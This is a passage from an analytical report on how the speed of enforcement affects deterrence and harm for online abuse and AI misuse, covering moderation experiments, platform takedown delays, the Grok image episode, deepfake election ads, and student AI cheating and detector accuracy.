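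A week later, the warned users had reduced the share of their tweets that contained hateful language by up to 10 per cent. The reduction was 15 to 20 per cent when the warning was more polite, according to CSMaP's *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), a summary from New York University. The effect had disappeared after a month. The accounts that sent the warnings belonged to researchers, who could not suspend anyone, so many of the warned users may have kept using hateful language, seen that nothing happened and stopped believing the threat.

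In summer 2020, Jiménez-Durán instead used reports to get Twitter itself to act. He collected 6,148 tweets that contained a slur, nearly always one about disability, and reported a random half of them for hateful conduct between five and 48 hours after they were posted. Twitter removed 3.5 per cent of the reported tweets within three weeks, compared with 2.1 per cent of the others. Reporting did not significantly change how active the users were or the share of their posts that was hateful. Hateful posts may have fallen slightly in the first three to five days, but any drop had disappeared by the end of the three weeks.

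Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderation does not necessarily make users more moderate, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because Twitter sanctioned so few users. Reporting led Twitter to remove about 43 extra tweets out of roughly 3,070. Even if removal had halved the hateful posts of the 43 users affected, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 1 per cent. Messages from Twitter suggest that it also sanctioned other users in ways outsiders cannot see, such as temporarily locking their accounts, but the total sanctioned was probably still a small minority.

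The people the tweets had replied to spent about 10 per cent more time on Twitter over the next three weeks if Jiménez-Durán had reported the tweet. A platform can therefore have good reasons to remove abuse even if the people who post it never change their behaviour.

He also surveyed 3,000 American users about the risk of a sanction for hate speech. Their median estimate was 36 per cent. In his own sample of tweets, the true figure within a month was between 3.6 and 9.1 per cent, depending on how strictly one defines hate speech, so users overestimated the risk by a factor of four to ten. A person who posts slurs every day soon has the chance to correct this belief, unlike someone who hardly ever breaks the rules. This supports the suspicion, raised by the Vienna tax experiment, that prompt and complete feedback could weaken deterrence on a platform that catches few offenders.

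Stricter enforcement across a whole country may achieve more than reports about individual tweets. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán find that Germany's law against online hate speech reduced hate both on social media and offline. General deterrence could have contributed, since more people would notice a national law than a reported tweet. But users also saw less hate, which can itself make them less hateful, so the result doesn't show how much the speed of removal mattered.

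The Twitter experiments would be difficult to repeat now. The platform, since renamed X, has changed its moderation. It has also made the necessary data harder to get, as Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* describes.

### Speed matters more when the effect is short

On all three platforms where researchers followed users for several weeks, most or all of the effect came early. Suspensions on Roblox made no visible difference after the first week, most of the improvement on Facebook happened in the first week, and the Twitter warnings stopped working within a month. The Czech drivers, by contrast, were still driving more slowly after 24 weeks.

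This affects the value of speed even if users react the same way to early and late sanctions. Suppose a sanction stops a user from offending for a week, after which they offend every day until the next sanction. If the enforcement lag is three weeks, they offend on 21 days out of every 28, or 75 per cent of the time. If the lag is one day, they offend on one day in eight, or 12.5 per cent of the time. Violations fall by five-sixths, even though each sanction still deters the user for only a week.

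For someone who behaves for 24 weeks after each sanction, the same change in the lag cuts the share of days with an offence from 11 per cent to less than 1. The relative reduction is large, but it prevents far fewer offences, so a platform whose users relapse quickly has more to gain from fast detection than a traffic authority does. The calculation assumes that the platform catches every relapse and that users have no second account, but many Roblox users apparently had one.

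### How a platform could test delay

The simplest trial would process cases in random order, as Dušek and Traxler did with speeding tickets. Suspensions and the average wait would stay the same, but whether a particular offender waited an hour or a week would be random. Researchers could then count offences during the wait separately from offences after the suspension ended. The first count would measure the direct benefit of stopping people sooner, and the second would show whether a prompt sanction is better at changing their behaviour.

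The Roblox trials were large enough to detect a change of 1.5 per cent in the share of users who reoffended. A trial of the same size could detect an effect of delay even if it were much smaller than that of longer suspensions. Platforms are willing to run experiments on this scale. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a test of guidance shown before posting, with 97,616 Reddit users. Some companies may already have tested delay without publishing the results.

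Researchers who cannot persuade a platform to cooperate can experiment on a simulated one. *VIRENA* (Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi, 2026) describes a tool that imitates Instagram, Reddit, WhatsApp and other services, and lets volunteers interact there with each other and with AI agents. The researcher sets how many seconds pass before an automatic moderator deletes a post or displays a warning, and can randomise the delay. The paper reports no results on delay.

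Such a simulation would be well suited to testing whether a response within seconds works better than one after several minutes, since present bias and ordinary discounting predict different outcomes there. It is less suited to testing delays of weeks. Volunteers also know they are in a study and have no account they care about losing.

### From abusive comments to paid misuse

Most of these studies concern people who insult or threaten others, often on impulse. The most similar AI misuse is also impulsive, such as when a teenager uses an image generator to make a humiliating picture of a classmate. Quick deletion with a clear warning might well prevent the next picture, at least for a week or so. However, every case in the Roblox trials began with a report from another player, and when someone misuses a chatbot in private, nobody else is there to report it. Only the AI company can notice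 the picture before it reaches the classmate.

People who misuse AI for money have less to learn from a warning than the Facebook and Reddit users, some of whom may not have known the rule or realised that they had broken it. A fraudster already knows that the platform forbids fraud, so a warning that identifies the offending post mainly reveals what the detector can recognise. The improvement after deletions on Facebook therefore probably overstates how much this group's behaviour would improve.

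A fraudulent advertisement earns money only while people can see it, so each hour by which the platform shortens the lag before deletion reduces the fraudster's income. Deleting an insult takes little away from its author once the target has read it. Speed can therefore matter more for misuse for profit than for abuse, even if the fraudster ignores warnings. The exception is misuse where the perpetrator has gained everything before anyone could react, such as a data theft.

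The finding that hiding comments failed may not carry over either. Someone who writes an angry comment might never find out that few people saw it, but the owner of a business that depends on views or sales would notice a sudden drop within days, and would then either give up or open another account.

The main reason to expect less from suspensions is that users can switch to second accounts. On Roblox, one- and three-day suspensions prevented only about a quarter to a third of reoffending while they lasted, even though those users had little reason to prepare for them. Suspensions would probably do even less to stop a group that creates accounts automatically and stores them for later use.

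## How long platforms take to remove harmful content

People who post a fake video or a humiliating picture usually want an audience. Deletion is often the first consequence they feel, and it also cuts off that audience. The longer a platform takes to delete the post, the more people can see it, even if deletion doesn't change the poster's later behaviour.

### Removal times on five platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms report their removals to a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the time from posting to removal in about half a million records from 2024 in which a platform had labelled the content illegal.

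| Platform | Records | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The averages come from fitting an *exponential survival curve* to the records, which means assuming that a post has the same chance of removal every day, however long it has been up. The share still online after t days is then e^(−t/τ), where e is about 2.718 and τ is the average delay. For Facebook, τ is 31 days, so the share after a week is e^(−7/31), or 0.80. Four in five of the illegal posts that Facebook eventually removed were therefore still up after a week. Half were gone after about three weeks, and 37 per cent remained after 31 days. Truong and colleagues call their averages optimistic, because the records contain more very long delays than the curve predicts.

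Removal times differ between platforms partly because they remove different kinds of content. About 92 per cent of YouTube's records concern copyright, where the average delay was 276 days. For hate speech, YouTube took 12 days and TikTok 10. TikTok removed content that endangered children after a day on average but took 54 days to remove fraud, so a scammer could earn money from a post for nearly two months.

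These records cover only a small part of moderation. In more than 99 per cent of cases, platforms cite their own terms of service instead of the law, which spares them a legal assessment. Those removals may well be faster. The database also omits posts that nobody removed. The audit excludes X because its records showed suspicious patterns.

Platforms give much shorter times in their own transparency reports because they count from when somebody reports the content. By that measure, the median time for most platforms was under 24 hours in 2024. Much of the delay therefore seems to occur before anyone detects or reports the post.

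### How much exposure removal prevents

Truong and colleagues simulated the effects of different removal delays, because it would be unethical to leave real illegal posts online as an experiment. Their model has 10,006 users, connected by about 1.8 million follower links from real Twitter data. At each step a user may write a post, share one from their feed or do nothing, and users prefer to share posts that are appealing, recent and popular. One post in a hundred is illegal. Each illegal post has a constant chance of removal at every step, set to match a chosen average delay. Once removed, it disappears from all feeds. The researchers ran the model 70 times for each delay and compared the results with 70 runs without removal.

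With an average delay of under nine hours, removal prevented 95 to 100 per cent of exposure, whether measured by the share of illegal posts in people's feeds, the number of views or the number of people who saw any illegal post. With an average delay of one day, views and viewers fell by only about 60 per cent. The benefit kept shrinking as delays grew, and beyond 46 days feeds contained about as much illegal content as without removal. TikTok and Facebook have average delays between one and 46 days, and the other three platforms take longer.

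Posting harmful content can still be profitable when platforms remove it quickly. Suppose a clip costs 2 to make with AI and would earn 100 from views if it stayed up. If the platform takes a day on average to remove it, the clip still earns about 40. If removal takes nine hours, the clip may earn 5, which is still more than it cost to make. A platform could therefore prevent nearly all the harm while the posts remained profitable, unless the poster also risks losing an account or paying a fine.

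The simulation cannot test whether faster removal deters anyone, because its users post just as much illegal content however quickly it is removed. The model therefore understates the value of speed if faster removal would lead real users to post less, and overstates it if they would repost the same material from new accounts. Truong and colleagues also assume that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones, and they leave out recommendations from accounts a user does not follow. YouTube relies heavily on search and recommendations, so a video can collect views for months, as the fake film trailers did. Removing such a video late probably prevents more exposure than the model suggests.

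### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can post images directly on Musk's platform X. On 29 December 2025 X offered users a feature for altering real photos, and many used it to undress people or put them in bikinis. According to Newswav, X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images after that, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

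The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images from an 11-day period as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from that period were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. Its estimate is higher partly because it also covers men and children and a slightly longer period. Some of the images may show consenting or invented people, so the number of victims is uncertain.

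The payoff cycle was probably only minutes long, since a user could ask Grok for an image and see it posted publicly almost at once. At the newspaper's lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Even if review took only two days, about 400,000 images would have been posted before the first ones were dealt with. X introduced restrictions 11 and 16 days after the launch. These were a form of incapacitation, because they limited the tool instead of acting on its users.

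Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt. Police have since arrested several people for making sexual images of children with Grok, in some cases after reports from X, and by July 2026 xAI had sued a user. These are severe sanctions, but they concern images of children, and the cases are very few compared with the number of images. Musk had also joined the trend by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, which he called "perfect". Anyone who watched thousands of such requests succeed in public would reasonably have thought the risk of punishment was low.

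### The 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the people shown, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms that fail to comply risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Act, signed in May 2025, also makes it a crime to publish such images.

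The removal rule did not yet apply when the Grok images spread, and some bikini pictures might not count as intimate images. Even under the rule, people would still have seen the images before they were removed. If somebody posts a picture on Friday evening, the person in it finds out on Monday morning and requests its removal at once, and the platform takes the full 48 hours, the picture is online for four and a half days. That is only a little less than TikTok's average of six days for intimate images in 2024, before the rule existed. Platforms can automatically block identical copies, but a user with an image generator can produce a slightly different picture in seconds.

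The most visible enforcement so far has been a set of warning letters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule against platforms, sent in May 2026 to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). The FTC said the companies appeared to have no process for people to request removal. It threatened penalties but did not impose any. The letters put pressure on the companies, but the risk to customers who make the pictures still depends on whether police and prosecutors pursue them.

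### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

An election advertisement has to influence people before they vote, and nothing that happens to the advertiser afterwards changes those votes. In the US midterms of 3 November 2026, many campaigns used AI to make ads, which ranged from generic footage of a handshake to deepfakes (realistic fabrications of a person's words or actions). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, that depicted his opponent James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.

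By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made at least partly with AI, and by early September it had found 164, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By 11 October it had found 220. Only 27 per cent carried an AI disclaimer (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*), leaving about 160 without one. The real number is probably higher, because undisclosed AI is hard to spot. Spending on AI-made ads eventually reached $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

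A missing disclaimer is not always illegal, and no federal rule requires one. *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) describes a June count of 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, of which 28 require disclosure and three ban some deepfakes outright. Many of these laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election and only to false depictions of candidates, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Courts have struck down similar laws in California and Hawaii, and a judge limited the enforcement of Montana's disclosure law in September 2026, weeks before the vote (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*).

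The first complaint under Colorado's deepfake disclosure law shows how slowly such cases can move. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, had posted an AI video of State Senator Cathy Kipp as a cashier refusing to hand over a customer's change. Kipp complained on 5 August, 90 days before the election. On 19 August the secretary of state's office decided to investigate, with a deadline of 18 September. The video was still online on 24 August, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported on 25 November, three weeks after the vote, that a hearing officer had dismissed the complaint because the video was satire, which the law protects. Two other complaints were still pending at that time.

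The investigation alone was scheduled to take 44 days from the complaint. On the same schedule, an investigation into a complaint filed after 20 September would not have finished before election day. Advertisers who wait until October therefore have much less to fear than those who start in August, although their ads appear just as people are deciding how to vote.

Oregon's secretary of state opened an investigation in July into AI videos by Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who had already lost his congressional primary in May, according to OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) recounts a second case, in which a political consultant complained two weeks before the November election about an apparently AI-edited photo that made a candidate for county chair look older and gloomier. The group behind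 the photo took it off its website the next day, after a reporter had called one of its donors, but the photo was still on Instagram a day later. The prospect of bad publicity before the vote seems to have worked faster than the legal process.

Even a prompt fine might not deter a well-funded campaign. In Michigan, the fine for an undisclosed AI ad is up to $250 for a first offence and $1,000 for later ones, according to Bridge Michigan. The 220 ads in the Wesleyan count cost an average of about $620,000 each to run, so such a fine would add very little to a campaign's advertising costs. Late rulings may still matter to parties and consultants, who will also work on the next election, but much less to a group that exists only to defeat one candidate.

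### The dispute over legal deadlines

Several European countries have tried fixed deadlines. Germany and Austria gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in 2020. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" rather than by a fixed deadline.

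In the simulation, removal within the first day brings the greatest benefit, which supports the case for deadlines. Large platforms also seem able to work that fast once they know about a post. In 2022 they reported removing 80 per cent of illegal content in Germany and Austria within 24 hours. A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a duty to be quick, because a regulator only has to compare two dates.

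But a deadline that starts when someone reports the content doesn't shorten the time before the report. Suppose a post stays up for 30 days before anyone reports it, and the platform then takes one more day to remove it. Removing it instantly after the report would cut the total from 31 days to 30, while finding it in half the time would cut the total to 16. Deadlines help most when someone notices the content quickly, as often happens with a deepfake of a well-known candidate.

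Opponents of deadlines worry mainly that platforms will remove lawful content to be safe. The US rule gives platforms an incentive to do this. If a platform thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a request is valid, and expects the FTC to penalise every failure, leaving the image up carries an expected penalty of about $530, which is more than almost any single post is worth to the platform.

The evidence that 24-hour removal laws lead platforms to delete legal comments is weaker than it first looks. Truong and colleagues cite a study by the Future of Free Speech project, which tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. In Germany, 99.7 per cent of the comments that disappeared from Facebook were legal, as were 98.9 per cent on YouTube. But the share was also between 87.5 and 94.6 per cent in France and Sweden, which had no general 24-hour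 law like Germany's. Platforms also delete a lot of legal abuse and spam under their own rules, and some people delete their own comments. At most, the German law might explain the difference between Germany and the other two countries.

The Colorado case is a clearer example of the risk. If the law had required platforms to take down the Kipp video within 48 hours of the complaint, lawful satire would have been offline for most of the campaign, and the Independence Institute would have won its case after the election. The French Constitutional Council raised a similar objection, finding that platforms often cannot tell whether content is illegal without careful assessment and that the French deadline left no time to wait for a judge to rule.

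Short deadlines also strain review teams. Suppose a platform's reviewers can properly assess 1,000 reports a day but receive 1,500. To meet a deadline, the platform has to hire more people, spend a third less time on each report or remove 500 posts a day without checking them. A large company can afford to hire, but the US rule also covers small websites where users post content.

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only obvious violations and make doubtful posts less visible while reviewers examine them. This would deprive most rule-breakers of their audience during the review, and wrongly accused creators could regain some of theirs later. But if reviewers cleared an election ad only after the vote, the restriction would have had the same effect as a ban.

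## Studies of AI cheating by students and researchers

A university can take longer to decide a doubtful case than a platform can when a video is spreading. If students expect somebody to notice their cheating, late punishment should deter them more than it deters most other misusers, because they keep the same identity and can still lose a grade or a degree later.

### How many students cheat, and how many get caught

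Nearly all students now use AI for assessed work, often with permission. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. By December 2025, 94 per cent had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from 89 per cent in the previous survey and just over half in the one before. The most common use was to have a chatbot explain concepts. A quarter had included AI-generated text in their work after editing it, and 12 per cent had included it directly, up from 3 per cent in 2024. These two groups may overlap. Some of the students who included AI text directly may have broken no rule, and 15 per cent of students thought that doing so was acceptable.

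In spring 2024, a much larger American survey by Igor Chirikov and colleagues asked more than 95,000 students at 20 research universities about cheating itself. The results appeared in *Science* in May 2026. The survey asked indirectly, to make cheating easier to admit. Chirikov told Kapoor of UC Berkeley in an interview that at least 9 per cent of AI users had cheated with it. About two-thirds of the students used AI, so that is roughly 6 per cent of everyone surveyed. Cheating was more common among daily users (26 per cent) than monthly users (7 per cent). Chirikov considers these numbers conservative, because students had to recognise that they had broken the rules and because AI use has grown a lot since 2024.

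Universities prove far fewer cases of AI cheating than student surveys suggest occur. British universities confirmed nearly 7,000 cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. These figures come from freedom-of-information requests by The Guardian, reported in NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). In HEPI's 2024 survey, 3 per cent of students had included AI text directly in their work. If all of them had cheated and nobody else had, universities would have caught about one in six. The true share is probably lower, because many students who edit AI text before using it also break the rules.

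Students suspected of AI cheating are fairly likely to be penalised. Sheffield had 92 suspected cases in 2023–24 and penalised 79 students, while Queen Mary University of London imposed penalties in all 89 of its cases, according to Times Higher Education's *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities*. Glasgow had penalised students in 78 of 130 cases and was still investigating others. Most cheaters therefore seem to escape at the detection stage of Nagin's chain of probabilities, and faster hearings would do little to make punishment more certain.

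The rise in AI cases does not prove that more students cheat. The Guardian's *Revealed* reports that confirmed cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000 students, and that early figures suggested a further drop to about 8.5. University of Colorado Boulder's *Academic Integrity in the Context of AI* cites several studies in which the overall rate of misconduct did not change after generative AI arrived. Some students have presumably switched from copying to chatbots. But if chatbot essays are harder to detect than copied ones, cheating could have increased even if the number of recorded cases stayed the same.

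### How well markers and software detect AI

In the best-known test of markers, from 2024, researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted ChatGPT's answers to take-home exams in several psychology modules. Markers failed to notice 94 per cent of them, according to the university's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*. On average, ChatGPT's answers also got higher grades than those of real students.

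Warning markers helps, though perhaps not much. In an older test by Perkins and colleagues, staff knew that some exam papers might come from GPT-4, and they reported 12 of the 22 AI-written papers. Turnitin, a program many universities use to check essays, flagged 20 of the 22, according to The Cheat Sheet's *New Research*. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* describes a 2025 study by Kofinas and colleagues, which found that experienced markers could not reliably distinguish human, AI-modified and AI-generated work even when told to look for AI use.

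Detection software has improved more than human markers have. In 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors and found them right less than 80 per cent of the time. In 2026, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues tested four detectors on 160 documents and found that false accusations were rare and that one detector performed well even on disguised AI text. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reviews both studies.

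The research institute Epoch AI tested three detectors on human passages, plain AI text and AI text that imitated a particular author. The 495 human passages dated from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 per cent. Each detector missed at most 0.7 per cent of the plain AI text but did much worse on the imitations, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A student can get the same effect by giving a chatbot some old essays to imitate. FICS Research's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) describes an even easier way to avoid detection, a simple change to the language model that made commercial detectors almost useless.

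Detectors also struggle with essays that mix human and AI writing. Luckhurst (2026), in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*, reports that Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which wrongly flagged none of the fully human ones but misjudged how much of the mixed ones came from AI. In the British survey, twice as many students edited AI text as pasted it in directly, so detectors work best on the less common of the two practices.

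These tests measure how software handles texts of known origin. A student's risk of being caught also depends on whether the university runs the software and whether a teacher acts on a flag, so none of the tests updates Reading's 94 per cent figure.

### What a 6 per cent risk adds up to

If markers notice 6 per cent of AI-written answers, as in the Reading test, a student who submits one has a 94 per cent chance of going undetected. A student who submits ten has a 54 per cent chance of going undetected every time (0.94 to the power of ten), and so a 46 per cent chance of being detected at least once. Over 30 pieces of work, the chance of being detected at least once rises to 84 per cent.

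The calculation assumes that each piece has an independent chance of being detected. But a method that fools one marker may fool all of them, and the risk over ten pieces would then be much closer to 6 per cent than to 46. If only half of detections lead to a penalty, the risk of a penalty is 3 per cent per piece and 26 per cent over ten. On the other hand, one proven case may lead the university to reread a student's earlier work.

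Students rarely decide about ten essays at once. The 46 per cent risk of being caught at least once should worry someone who plans to use a chatbot for a whole degree, but a student with an essay due tomorrow faces only the 6 per cent risk for that essay. The risk is still 6 per cent for the tenth essay if the first nine go undetected, and it may seem lower, as it did for the Viennese taxpayers after rounds without an audit.

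If a chatbot essay is worth 100 to a student in saved time and a better grade, and the student runs a 6 per cent risk of being penalised, the penalty has to be a loss of about 1,670 to outweigh the benefit. Failing an assignment that the student can repeat might be a loss of 500, which is too little. Losing the degree might be a loss of 20,000, which is more than enough if it happens soon.

Universities such as Drexel can also revoke a degree years later, so students can still be punished after they graduate. A student with the same annual discount factor as the pardoned Italian prisoners, 0.74, would treat a loss of 20,000 in ten years as a loss of only about 980 today. Even a 6 per cent risk of revocation would then mean an expected loss of just 59, too little to deter cheating. A more patient student, with a discount factor of 0.95, would treat the same loss as almost 12,000 today, so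 a risk of about 1 in 120 would be enough to outweigh the gain.

The real risk is probably not that high, since universities have little reason to re-examine the essays of people who have left. But a stored essay is a little like a DNA sample in a police database, because the student cannot change it after submission and cannot know what detectors will find in it in five years. Any such finding would still need other evidence to support it, and that evidence may be gone by then.

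The threat of accusation seems to be deterring fewer students. In the latest British survey, 42 per cent of students said the risk of being accused of cheating makes them less likely to use AI, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. It was still the most common reason. The share put off by their institution's bans or discouragement fell from 31 to 21 per cent. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that more institutions may be embracing AI. Students may also have noticed how rarely anyone gets caught, though the survey did not ask them to estimate the risk.

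### Warnings, tutorials and announced checks

Teaching students the rules can reduce cheating without making them more afraid. In *Rational Ignorance in Education*, Dee and Jacob (2010) ran a field experiment with 28 courses at a selective American institution in autumn 2007. They paired the courses, mostly by teacher or department, and randomly chose one in each pair. Students in the chosen courses had to click through an 18-screen plagiarism tutorial and take a short quiz before they could upload an essay. None of the 573 students knew about the study.

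Dee and Jacob checked more than 1,200 essays with Turnitin and read the suspicious ones by hand, because many of the matches were properly quoted text. In the courses without the tutorial, 3.3 per cent of essays contained plagiarism, nearly always a few sentences without a source. The tutorial reduced this by about two percentage points, or roughly two-thirds. When they averaged by course rather than by essay, the rate without the tutorial was 5.6 per cent, and their preferred estimate was that the tutorial reduced it by 2.3 points, or 41 per cent. Most of the improvement came from students with low admission-test scores, who plagiarised the most.

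The tutorial probably worked mainly by teaching students what plagiarism is and how to avoid it. In a survey after the course, almost everyone who had taken the tutorial correctly answered three questions about plagiarism, compared with 87 per cent of the others. The tutorial did not significantly change how likely students thought it was that a professor would notice plagiarism, respond to it or report it. But only half of the students answered the survey, so it could have missed a small change.

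The title refers to students who don't bother to learn the rules because they expect no serious consequences. AI rules give them more to learn, since one course may allow chatbots in exams while another bans them altogether. A tutorial could therefore prevent much accidental misuse. It should do much less to stop a student who has a chatbot write the whole essay, knowing it is forbidden. Teaching doesn't always succeed, either. *The quizzical failure of a nudge on academic integrity education* (Allard, Armond and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which a nudge failed to improve such lessons.

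Threats have produced larger changes, but in weaker studies. Dee and Jacob cite a study by Bilic-Zulle and colleagues of Croatian medical students, whose school warned of penalties and announced that it would use detection software. The share of essays with more than a tenth of their text copied then fell from 66 to 11 per cent. The study compared different year groups, and the warnings probably also taught students what was forbidden. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) reports that a warning about Turnitin at the University of Botswana accompanied a much smaller fall, from 20.5 to 16.2 per cent.

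Tabach's own experiment tested such a warning on people writing with AI. Tabach asked 21 volunteers to write short opinion pieces on remote work, gave them access to a chatbot, and told 12 of them that an AI detector would analyse the result. The warning made no measurable difference, and both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98. With so few writers, the experiment could have missed even a sizeable effect, and the writers faced no consequences if they were detected.

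Tabach also showed 251 people pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's text 54 per cent of the time. This could mean that warned writers disguised the AI's work instead of using less of it. But the statistical test treated nearly 2,000 judgements as independent when they all concerned the same 41 texts, so one or two unusually human-sounding texts could have produced the difference.

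Surveys on AI rules point in different directions. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that students at a selective American college said they would use AI less under stricter policies, but that many did not know the rules. *Student Perceptions of AI-Assisted Writing and Academic Integrity* (2025), a survey of 401 American students, found that students' ethical beliefs predicted their use of AI in writing better than institutional policies did. Students' predictions of how they would respond to stricter rules are weak evidence of how they behave close to a deadline. Neither study varied how long students waited for a penalty.

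### Proof and false accusations

The collapse in scores in Roberto Serrano's class at Brown University was strong evidence of cheating in the class, but not by any particular student. Topaz and Bahl analysed the published scores of the 59 students who finished the course. If both exams had measured the students' own ability, those who did well on one should usually have done well on the other, even if the final was harder or made everyone nervous. Their simulations of such innocent explanations gave correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 between the two scores, whereas the actual correlation was 0.06.

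Topaz and Bahl then shuffled the final scores among the students many times and compared these random pairings with the real one. They found no detectable difference, although the test would have found a link of the expected strength more than 90 per cent of the time. Students' midterm scores were therefore of almost no use in predicting their final scores. Answers from a chatbot would explain this, but so would a final on largely different material. It is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right or who cheated.

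According to press reports, about 22 of the 27 students who left after Serrano announced the supervised final had perfect midterm scores, compared with 23 of the 59 who stayed. These numbers are approximate, since 22 and 23 add up to more than the roughly 40 perfect scores reported for the whole class. The announcement may have prompted students who had cheated to leave, but it came too late to deter anyone from cheating on the midterm.

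A detector at least points to an individual, but even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 essays.

| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
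| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |

As deterrence reduces cheating, a larger share of accused students are innocent. If a university acted on every flag, honest students, like cheaters, would face a risk of being accused that grows with each essay. If 1 per cent of honest essays are falsely flagged, an honest student who writes 30 essays has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

AI detectors may wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than other writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. In July 2025, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published four cases of students accused of AI misconduct. It upheld or partly upheld three of the complaints. Three of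 the four cases involved international or second-language students, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*. One university had never considered that Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

Turnitin says it designed its detector to avoid unfounded accusations. According to Luckhurst, in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, the company reports no AI score below 20 per cent, aims for fewer than 1 per cent false positives and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. Some newer detectors do better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent or less without losing accuracy. Epoch AI found no errors in 495 passages, which is also encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6 per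 cent. Those passages came from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, so they don't show how second-language students would fare.

Another reply is that a flag only opens an investigation. The Cheat Sheet makes this argument and points out that staff in the Perkins test reported barely half of the AI papers, which hardly suggests that universities rush to convict. This is reassuring about verdicts, but the investigation itself can distress students. Students who went through proceedings for paying others to do their work described "mess, stress and trauma" to researchers whom Topaz and Bahl cite. Students whom nobody has accused can also be afraid. In the British survey, one student who had never used AI to write an assignment described constant worry about AI detection, and another avoided certain words in essays.

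Universities can protect innocent students by asking for drafts, checking the sources and talking to the student about the work. These steps lengthen the enforcement lag, but they weaken deterrence only slightly if students respond to delay as the Czech drivers did. The delay mainly harms honest students who have to wait to be cleared.

### Fabricated papers and AI-written reviews

Researchers, like students, have one name and one record, but their rewards are harder to take back. A publication counts towards a job, a grant or a promotion as soon as it appears, while a retraction often takes years. Paper mills, which sell authorship of fabricated papers, profit from this delay. Suppose a journal publishes such a paper and retracts it three years later. By then the buyer may have a permanent post, and the mill will have spent the fee. The retraction can still embarrass the buyer, whose name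 is on the paper, but the mill can continue under another name.

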